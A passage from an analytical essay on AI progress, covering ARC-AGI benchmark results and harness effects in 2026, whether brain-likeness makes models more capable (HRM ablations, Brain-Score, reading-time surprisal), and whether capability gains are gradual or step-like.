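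Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored only 3%. The two o3 scores aren't strictly comparable, because the version OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly, but through many intermediate values. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by adding a loop that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers. In the annual competition, where entrants have much less computing power, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams passed 85%.

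The cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle also fell, from about $26 for the test version of o3 to 17 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about $5 for a person. The gradual view fits this period well, because once models could reason at length, developers needed only about 14 months of refinement to get from 3% to over 90%.

### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize suspects that some of the improvement came from training on ARC-like tasks. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC or its colour scheme, so the model was almost certainly trained on ARC data.

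A developer could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles would contain little that was new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, accidentally or deliberately, but doesn't know how much it has helped. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI reasoning still depends on how much a model already knows about a subject.

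Whether such practice is a problem depends on what people think intelligence is. In Chollet's formula, a million practice puzzles count as experience, so the same score shows less intelligence. Lampinen could reply that people also need practice to become flexible. Both would want to know whether practice with grid puzzles helps with anything else. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both sets of puzzles but only 7.8% on the games, a gap that struck Alberto Romero in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The gap is weak evidence that the practice failed to transfer, because the low score depended heavily on the test's software.

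### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing happens until they act. Players are told to win but not how. In tu93, for example, they have to discover that they are in a maze, what they control and where it should go. They also have to deal with guards and moving patrols. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

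Separately from the scored test, ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra play tu93 with a programming tool. The human players had no aids, not even a notepad. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added programs to fight guards and predict the patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the around ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. An ordinary person would therefore score well below 100%, so a model could beat most people before it reached the official human level.

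### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game compared with the number people need. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For each level a model completes, its score is:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If people need 20 moves, the scores are:

| AI moves | Compared with people | Level score |
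|---|---|---|
| 20 | the same | 100% |
| 40 | twice as many | 25% |
| 80 | four times as many | 6.25% |
| 200 | ten times as many | 1% |

In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves, so a model that needed ten times as many would score zero. Later levels count for more because they draw on what players learned in earlier ones. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first.

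Squaring the ratio can make steady improvement look sudden. A system that started at eight times the human number of moves and halved its moves each year would score 1.6%, 6.25%, 25% and then 100%. But squaring is probably not the main reason scores rose so fast in 2026. ARC Prize found that once a model works out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected models to finish games with far more moves than people. Low scores therefore came mostly from levels that models never finished. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which ARC Prize traced scores below 1% to recurring errors in reasoning.

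ARC Prize also changed the human baseline shortly after the launch. In March 2026, it compared models with the second-best of about ten players, but one lucky choice by that player could set an almost unbeatable standard. In April it switched to the median of the players who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for one poor result.

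If the second-best player took 16 moves and the median player took 20, a model that took 40 would have scored 16% under the old baseline and 25% under the new one. ARC Prize says the two changes together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives scores at the March launch of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26% for GPT-5.4, while the April paper gives 0.50% and 0.20%. An easier baseline can't lower a score, so GPT-5.4's fall must have another cause, such as a new run.

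So the change of baseline explains almost none of the rise from March to September. It could matter more for whether Astra is better than people, because the median player is easier to beat than the second-best. But Astra beat the median player comfortably in OpenAI's harness, using 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how scores on the secret games rose during 2026. "Provider's harness" means software that uses the memory features the model's developer offers customers.

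| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Reported in December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
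| Reported in December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points when both used the standard harness and 62 when both used OpenAI's.

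ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with the reasoning setting at "none" than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. There can't have been much hidden reasoning to preserve in the "none" run, so most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game. This doesn't contradict Chollet's argument about pretraining, because OpenAI had trained Astra well beyond pretraining, and it could still reason in its visible replies.

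The right score depends on the comparison. People who played the games remembered their earlier moves, so OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the human conditions. But ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where part of the challenge is knowing what to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, if developers report them, but rejects software built for the test. It also raises the possibility that the standard harness gave Claude models memory features that OpenAI's models lacked. If so, some of the difference between Sol and Opus 5 came from the software.

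Software built for particular games can raise scores without making a model more flexible. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's harness contains no strategies for the games and helped Astra across the whole secret set, so its effect is much better evidence of general ability.

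Results with other software suggest that much of this ability existed before Astra. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this harness and 95% with it. The public games are easier, the harness's designers could study them, and the team reran games with poor scores and kept the better score. Even so, the result is hard to explain if Sol couldn't work out the rules of a new game. It fits Minsky's idea that a new ability can come from a new arrangement of existing parts.

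Astra did something similar without such detailed guidance. It recorded the games in its own compact notation, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a coloured part. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model was building symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had recommended for years. He was right that such models are useful, but he and Davis had wanted designers to build in some of the necessary structure, whereas Astra devised its notation while playing. That supports Lampinen's view that suitable training can produce abilities that critics expected designers to add by hand.

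Evidence from the open competition supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won a mid-year prize with a small open model, found that hand-made tools made the model worse. The team credited its progress to better underlying models and to showing the model the game as both a picture and text. Tufa Labs later won the final competition with a score of 72.56%.

### Whether it was a leap

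The standard scores look more like a steep climb than the "step-function change" ARC Prize called Astra. Sol scored roughly five times the record set by Opus 4.8, Opus 5 scored roughly four times as much as Sol, and Astra roughly doubled Opus 5's score. Romero wrote in July that extending the line on the chart would lead anyone to expect models to master the games by the end of the year. Astra reached 99.9% sooner than that in OpenAI's harness, but the best standard score was still 81.2% in December. Astra's result was a jump compared with what most people expected in March, but not compared with Romero's forecast two months before its release.

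The threshold view fits the results for single games better. A player who misses one essential rule may never finish a level, while one who understands all the rules can play as well as a person, which is the all-or-nothing pattern ARC Prize found. But models became able to solve different games at different times, so the overall score passed through 8% and 30% as it rose. If these results contain thresholds, there are many, and together they produce a curve consistent with the gradualist view.

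Training on similar games could have contributed to Astra's score. Developers can generate practice games as easily as practice puzzles, and ARC Prize can't inspect a commercial model's training data. ARC Prize made the secret games different from the public ones to limit this advantage, and nobody has found evidence of such training in Astra comparable to the colour numbers in Gemini's reasoning. Heavy practice would weaken the claim that Astra learns as efficiently as people, but it would matter less to a gradualist, who expects flexibility to come from broad practice.

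The number of moves is also only one measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game. GPT-6.2 Astra reduced the cost to about $75. People would still be ahead under a definition that counted money or computing, though the gap is closing quickly.

People who reject human-likeness as a measure can also find support in these games. A model that needs half as many moves as people plays better than they do, but less like them. The cap on level scores hides most of that difference.

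The form of the games is the best reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% shows general intelligence. Each game has fixed rules, a definite way to win and no element of chance. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus expects models to struggle much more with open-ended tasks, where nobody can check the answer automatically. His view has some support, since Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model often can't tell what a user wants. A game's goal is hidden but fixed, and finishing a level confirms it. A user's goal can be vague or change halfway through, and the user may not notice for weeks that the model got it wrong.

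ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. AI has mastered each ARC test faster than the last. It took five years to reach 87.5% on the original puzzles, at most 16 months to pass 90% on the second set and less than six months to reach 99.9% on the games. But the starting scores, 0%, 3% and under 1%, haven't improved. That fits the missing-ingredient view, although ARC Prize chooses tasks that are hard for current models, so the low starting scores are partly by design. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will be more informative than how quickly they rise, because developers won't have had a chance to prepare for the test.

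## Whether resemblance to the brain makes AI more capable

Biological inspiration and brain-likeness could each make AI more capable, and they need separate tests. A designer can test inspiration by borrowing an idea from the brain and seeing whether a system improves. Researchers can test brain-likeness by checking whether systems that match brain recordings more closely are more capable.

### A programme to build a toddler

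From 2005 to 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures. It aimed to produce agents, with robotic or simulated bodies, that could learn and be taught like people. The psychologist Shane Mueller, who helped design the programme's tests, explains in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* that the agents were meant to match a typical two-year-old, who can build a tower, name pictures and find hidden objects.

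One set of tests, the biovalidity assessments, would have checked how closely each agent's processing resembled the brain's. Mueller's team wanted these tests to catch ordinary AI programs whose designers had merely matched the programs' parts to brain regions. The agents would also have faced complex scenarios and a "Cognitive Decathlon" of about 20 smaller tasks, from recognising a rotated object to learning a new verb.

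The Decathlon tested agents first for human-level performance and later for human-likeness. In one task, an agent had to visit every light in a room by a short route. People usually find a route about 5% longer than the shortest, and the time they take rises in proportion to the number of lights. An agent that searched for hours and found the shortest route would have beaten people without resembling them. In another task, a light was more likely to be in some hiding places than others, and the odds could change partway through, much as the rule does in card sorting.

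No agent ever took the tests, because DARPA funded only the design phase. The programme therefore produced no evidence on whether biological inspiration helps, though *The Cognitive Decathlon* (Mueller, 2010) reports that many of the tasks later became available in software for psychology experiments. Even a full trial would have shown little about flexibility. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy sorted 23 of the tasks using the theory of mental abilities that *A Definition of AGI* later adopted, and marked only two as drawing on reasoning about new problems.

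Simpson and Twardy also describe a case in which human-like behaviour came from practice. In the Stroop test, people see a word such as "red" in green ink and must name the ink colour, but they often read the word instead. A simple neural network showed the same weakness when researchers trained it more on reading words than on naming colours.

In *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, Momennejad (2022) proposes rating research separately on human-like behaviour, neural plausibility and engineering, because success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. For instance, a superhuman chess program is an engineering achievement, but it doesn't play like a person or explain anything about the brain.

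Convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image, are a stronger case for borrowing from biology. About four decades ago, Kunihiko Fukushima modelled a forerunner of these networks on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. One of its descendants, AlexNet, helped start the current AI boom in 2012. The borrowed idea made AI much more capable, but it didn't make its behaviour fully human-like. Momennejad points out that these networks can misclassify an image after a change too faint for people to see.

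### Taking a brain-inspired model apart

One successful idea from biology doesn't show that others will help. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave researchers a newer idea to test. It presented a small network, HRM, based on three features of the brain: areas arranged in a hierarchy, areas that work at different speeds, and feedback connections between areas. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates once, and its new state guides the next round of fast updates. An outer loop repeats the whole process to refine the answer.

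HRM has 27 million adjustable connections, far fewer than a large language model. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 1,000 ARC examples, plus altered copies of them. It scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

They also looked for signs of brain-likeness. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher areas varies in more independent ways than activity in lower areas. Researchers measure this with the participation ratio:

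participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

Each variance measures how much the activity changes along one independent direction. If the activity changes equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it changes along only one, the ratio is 1. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow module had a ratio of about 90, about three times the fast module's ratio of about 30. The two modules had almost equal ratios before training. In the mouse cortex, the corresponding multiple was about 2.25. Wang and colleagues accept that this evidence is only correlational, so it doesn't show that the pattern helped HRM solve puzzles.

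ARC Prize then tested HRM on its hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, called the first score impressive for such a small model. To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers changed them one at a time and measured the effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

| Change | Result |
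|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a standard transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one round of refinement in training instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score roughly doubles |
| Leave out the 560 training puzzles that are not part of the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make at most 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

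HRM performed only slightly better than a transformer, the standard network design behind language models, so its fast and slow modules, the most distinctive idea it took from the brain, made little difference. Even this small gap may overstate the modules' value, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the improvement came from learning to refine an answer repeatedly.

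This repetition is a good idea, and the brain may have inspired it too. Wang and colleagues list feedback loops among their three principles and link their method of training after each pass to brain rhythms. But other engineers had already used a similar loop in an earlier design, the Universal Transformer.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept the repetition and dropped the biological arguments. Its Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with one small network of at most 7 million connections, yet it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 55% to 87%. Giving it two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered the Sudoku score to 82%. Wang's team had also used a training shortcut that they considered more biologically plausible than the usual method, because it adjusts the network using only its last few steps. Adding a similar shortcut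 to the new model lowered its Sudoku score to 56.5%.

Later work supports ARC Prize's conclusion. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a transformer with a refinement loop but no hierarchy solved slightly more of the hard Sudoku puzzles than HRM did. By interfering with HRM's modules while it worked, they also found that the slow module held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast module held much of the developing route in mazes. The modules therefore don't have the fixed roles of planner and worker that the brain analogy suggests.

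HRM's score is also weak evidence of flexibility. A person works out an ARC puzzle's rule on the spot, whereas HRM receives a label that identifies the puzzle and learns during training what the label means. Its training data includes the examples for the test puzzles, though not the answers, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose label was not in that data.

### How Brain-Score works

HRM's comparison with mice was a rough measure of brain-likeness. Brain-Score, a public set of tests for vision models, compares networks with brains in more detail. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) describe how it works in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. Researchers show monkeys a set of images and record the activity of cells in several areas of the visual system, then show the same images to a network. For two of the areas, the set has 2,560 images.

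The researchers use 90% of the images to find the weighted combination of the network's units that best predicts each recording. They then predict the recordings for the other 10% and correlate the predictions with the real activity. They repeat this ten times with different divisions of the images and adjust the result for the highest score the recordings allow. A separate behavioural test checks whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do.

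A good score shows that the network contains information useful for predicting the brain's activity. It doesn't show that the network processes an image the way the brain does, because the researchers choose the weights that give the best fit. Two very different networks that can distinguish faces from cars could both predict the activity of a cell that responds mainly to faces.

### Better vision and a worse match

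In the years after AlexNet, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to match monkey brains better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend ended at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variation in the brain recordings. Networks with higher accuracy than that tended to match less well. EVA-02, a 2023 model that recognised objects better than people did, matched no better than a small model from 2019.

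Linsley and colleagues think the networks had found different ways to recognise objects. They asked people to mark the parts of images that mattered for recognition, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network most. Accurate networks relied more on clues that people tend to ignore, such as background textures and watermarks. Training networks to use the features people use was enough to improve their match with monkey brains.

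Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that the match levelled off rather than fell. The curves they fitted for brain and behaviour have quite different limits:

match with brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the amount of computing used in training. More computing brings the match with the brain closer to 0.48 but never beyond it, while the match with behaviour keeps approaching 1. Each tenfold increase in computing removes only about 13% of the remaining difference. If the curves hold for much larger networks, developers could eventually build one that makes nearly the same mistakes as a primate while its internal activity still differs considerably.

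Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, reached a more optimistic conclusion after comparing 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. More capable models matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, brain-likeness also rose before performance did, so they suggested that it may be a necessary step.

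The studies are hard to compare because they used different measures of similarity and different kinds of brain data. Shen's team used human scans, which blur together the activity of many cells, while Linsley and colleagues used recordings from electrodes inside the brain. The order of events in training also doesn't show what caused what, because a network may first learn general features that help to predict brain activity and only later learn to use them well.

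More recent results suggest that language models' similarity to the brain also levels off as the models grow. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion connections matched brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, though models with 1 billion did worse. This is compatible with Shen's strong correlation if most of the improvement comes early.

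Researchers also disagree about how to measure resemblance to the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different vision models can get similar brain-alignment scores, and proposes checking whether a model reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) argues that language models match the brain mostly because both represent the meanings of words in stable ways. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a model and a brain process language in the same way.

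### Word prediction and reading speed

People tend to slow down at unexpected words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, its surprisal should predict how long the reader spends on each word.

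At first, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting human reading times. From about 2022, researchers found that larger models predicted reading times less well. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that these predictions improved until about 2 billion words of training, then got worse. Rare words explain part of this. A large model trained on many mentions of an obscure town may predict its name easily, while most readers still pause at it.

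The decline has held up in later work. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that it didn't arise because models had already seen the test passages, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar decline in predicting brain scans. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (October 2026) still describes the decline as an emerging pattern, mostly in English, and suggests that it may depend on the kind of text.

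*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers an explanation that makes the decline less important for theories of intelligence. Using eye movements from 470 people, the study found that reading times correlated best with very simple statistics, such as how often a word occurs or how often it follows the word before it. Language models predicted reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions were most like these statistics. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so their eyes often start moving on before the brain has fully combined it with the rest of the sentence.

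If this is right, reading times mostly measure quick, shallow expectations. A model could become less like people in this respect while becoming more like them in how it understands a whole paragraph. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) likewise argues that the likeness is inside the models. Even so, the reading results are good evidence that better prediction doesn't make a model more human-like in every way.

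### Taking the match away

None of these comparisons shows whether resembling the brain helps a model or just accompanies other improvements. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this by deliberately changing how well models matched brain activity. They used three small language models and brain scans from people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show. They trained one version of each model to keep predicting text well while making its internal activity a poor predictor of the scans. A control version had the same training with the scans in the wrong order, so there was no real match to remove.

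The researchers compared the versions on more than 200 language tests. The versions that had lost their match to the brain scans did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning. The versions trained to match the scans more closely did better than the others. The results were weaker for GPT-2, one of the three models. With one set of scans, the difference just missed statistical significance, and with the other it was inconsistent.

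This experiment is the best evidence that brain-likeness can matter, because the researchers changed brain-likeness directly. But brain activity during reading carries information about grammar and meaning, so training a model to discard whatever predicts the brain scans could also make it discard information that any good language system needs. Another limitation is that the tests measured knowledge of language rather than the ability to adapt when a rule changes.

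### Data and energy

People need far less text to learn than AI models do, which is one of the strongest reasons to look to biology for ideas. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion pieces of text, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. The gap in total experience is smaller, since children also learn from what they see.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Meta's figures for computing time and chip power imply that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took up to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, roughly 6,000 times as much as the brain. But Meta can copy the trained model as often as it likes, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If 6,000 copies each did the work of one educated adult, the training energy per copy would be about the same as the energy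 a brain uses in 20 years.

Once trained, a machine can use less energy than a brain for the same task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. A machine could easily use less energy to translate a page than the translator's brain does. An agent that reasons for hours uses far more energy than a single text request.

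*Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) argues that AI has mostly copied the brain's structure and should copy what the brain does, including learning from a few examples. The proposal is a conceptual framework that still needs testing. The evidence on structure is mixed. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, networks with feedback connections matched the brain better than other networks when trained on few images, but this advantage faded with more training data. HRM learned from few examples, but so did the Tiny Recursive Model, which didn't use HRM's biological arguments.

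Borrowing ideas from the brain may therefore help most where data is scarce, such as when an assistant has to learn one employer's preferences from a few weeks of work.

### An experiment on brain-likeness and flexibility

To find out whether brain-likeness makes AI more flexible, researchers could extend Merlin and Toneva's method. They would train several versions of the same network on the same data with the same amount of computing, changing only how closely each matches the brain. The versions should do equally well on ordinary tasks. Researchers would then give them tasks in which the rule changes without warning, including kinds of change that the instructions never mention.

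The brain recordings should come from people who are changing rules themselves. The match should also hold for new people and by more than one measure, or a network might learn the quirks of one set of scans. A second comparison would test networks with and without a part borrowed from the brain, as ARC Prize did with HRM, but the networks would have equal computing as well as equal size. The two comparisons would distinguish the effect of matching a brain from that of borrowing its design.

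Gradualists who think flexibility comes from broad training would expect resemblance to the brain to make little lasting difference. A more brain-like network might learn faster at first, but other networks should catch up as their training broadens. If the brain-like network kept a large advantage after much more training, that would count against this explanation of flexibility. Gradualism could still be right, because small steps could have produced the advantage.

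People who think the missing ingredient is a feature of the brain should expect more brain-like networks to do better, especially on the unmentioned rules. Their case would be strongest if, across many designs, networks that matched the brain more closely were also more flexible, and the control versions showed no such gain.

On the threshold view, brain-likeness might have no visible effect until the network also has good memory, perception and planning. If so, the same increase in likeness should help a nearly complete system much more than a weak one. Loosemore's advice to stay close to the human design implies a bolder prediction, that designs further from the brain will be harder to improve.

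People who reject human-likeness as a measure expect no reliable link between how closely a system resembles the brain and how flexible it is. They would have to reconsider if the most brain-like systems were consistently the most flexible, even compared with very different designs given the same computing power and training.

If resembling the brain made no difference to AI's capability, that would count against the view that a closer match with brain recordings will supply what AI lacks. It would not refute Marcus, whose explicit symbols could run on a machine unlike a brain, or Sutton, who wants systems that keep learning from experience. Pezzulo and Levin look beyond the brain to principles that living things used long before they had nervous systems, such as building themselves from parts that pursue their own goals. A network could closely match brain recordings without having any of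 these properties.

The recordings could also miss the important mechanism. The scanner in the Harry Potter study took one image every two seconds, while a new word appeared every half-second, so each image covered about four words. If people use a signal lasting a tenth of a second to change rules, a network could match the scans very well without having any similar signal.

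## Whether the record of AI progress shows a slope or steps

Test scores are far more plentiful than brain recordings, and researchers have kept them for years. The scores could in principle show whether AI has advanced steadily or in steps, although the choice of scoring rule can create a step or remove one.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing while large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion connections, and then scores rose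 sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced the effect. They had GPT-3 models add pairs of four-digit numbers and multiply pairs of two-digit numbers. Under the usual rule, only a perfect answer counts, so a model that gives 8,479 for 4,821 + 3,657 gets no credit, although only the last digit is wrong. When they scored the same answers by how many pieces of each answer would have to change to make it correct, the sharp rise became a smooth improvement.

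They also gave the smaller models many more questions. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so a short test can't distinguish a weak ability from no ability. On longer tests, the small models did slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

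Wei and colleagues had already accepted that strict scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but doubted that it explained every case. Later work suggests they were right to doubt it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text, regardless of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

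Averages can also hide sudden changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained networks of the same size many times, changing only the random starting point. On tasks such as counting, some runs learned the task and others failed almost completely. As the networks grew, the mix of successes and failures changed gradually. So average performance can change smoothly even when each network either has an ability or doesn't.

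### One scale from many tests

Another problem with any single test is that it covers a limited range. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, so the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle even if the models improve steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by joining many tests into one scale. Its basic assumption is an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

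Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and steepness 0.1. A model with ability 140 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the published scores at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap between the tests they take. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

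OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scores lie close to two straight lines. The newer line also starts higher, at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, when the older line was at 132.6.

By June 2026 the newer line had reached 162, about 18 points above where the older line would have been. About a quarter of that gap comes from the jump at the start of the newer line, and the rest comes from its steeper slope.

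Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress, checking how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Two straight lines did best on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. But several curves that bend upwards continuously did nearly as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once or has been speeding up all along.

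A single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in pace could be hard to detect. The exception still matters because the other measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without easily checked answers.

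The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which estimated the date from the data, put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The record score for models without reasoning also sped up, rising by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by about 11 points a year from then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Either something besides reasoning was already speeding up progress, or the early scores are misleading. GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130, a range wide enough to change the first rate a great deal.

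### Jumps measured in years of progress

A jump of "six points" means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to cover it. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention beats the expected level by 20 units, the jump equals ten years of progress.

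In 2020 the group reported on 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The largest came from nuclear weapons, which increased the energy released by a given weight of explosive by an amount that would otherwise have taken thousands of years to achieve. Most inventions, including many famous ones, did not produce a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress.

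By the same method, o1-mini arrived about ten months early. It scored 136.6 on the index in September 2024, 6.6 points above the record of 130.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet set in June. That gain would have taken a little over a year at Epoch's older rate, but it came in just under three months. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's score goes down to 133.0, though, and at that level the model was only about three months early.

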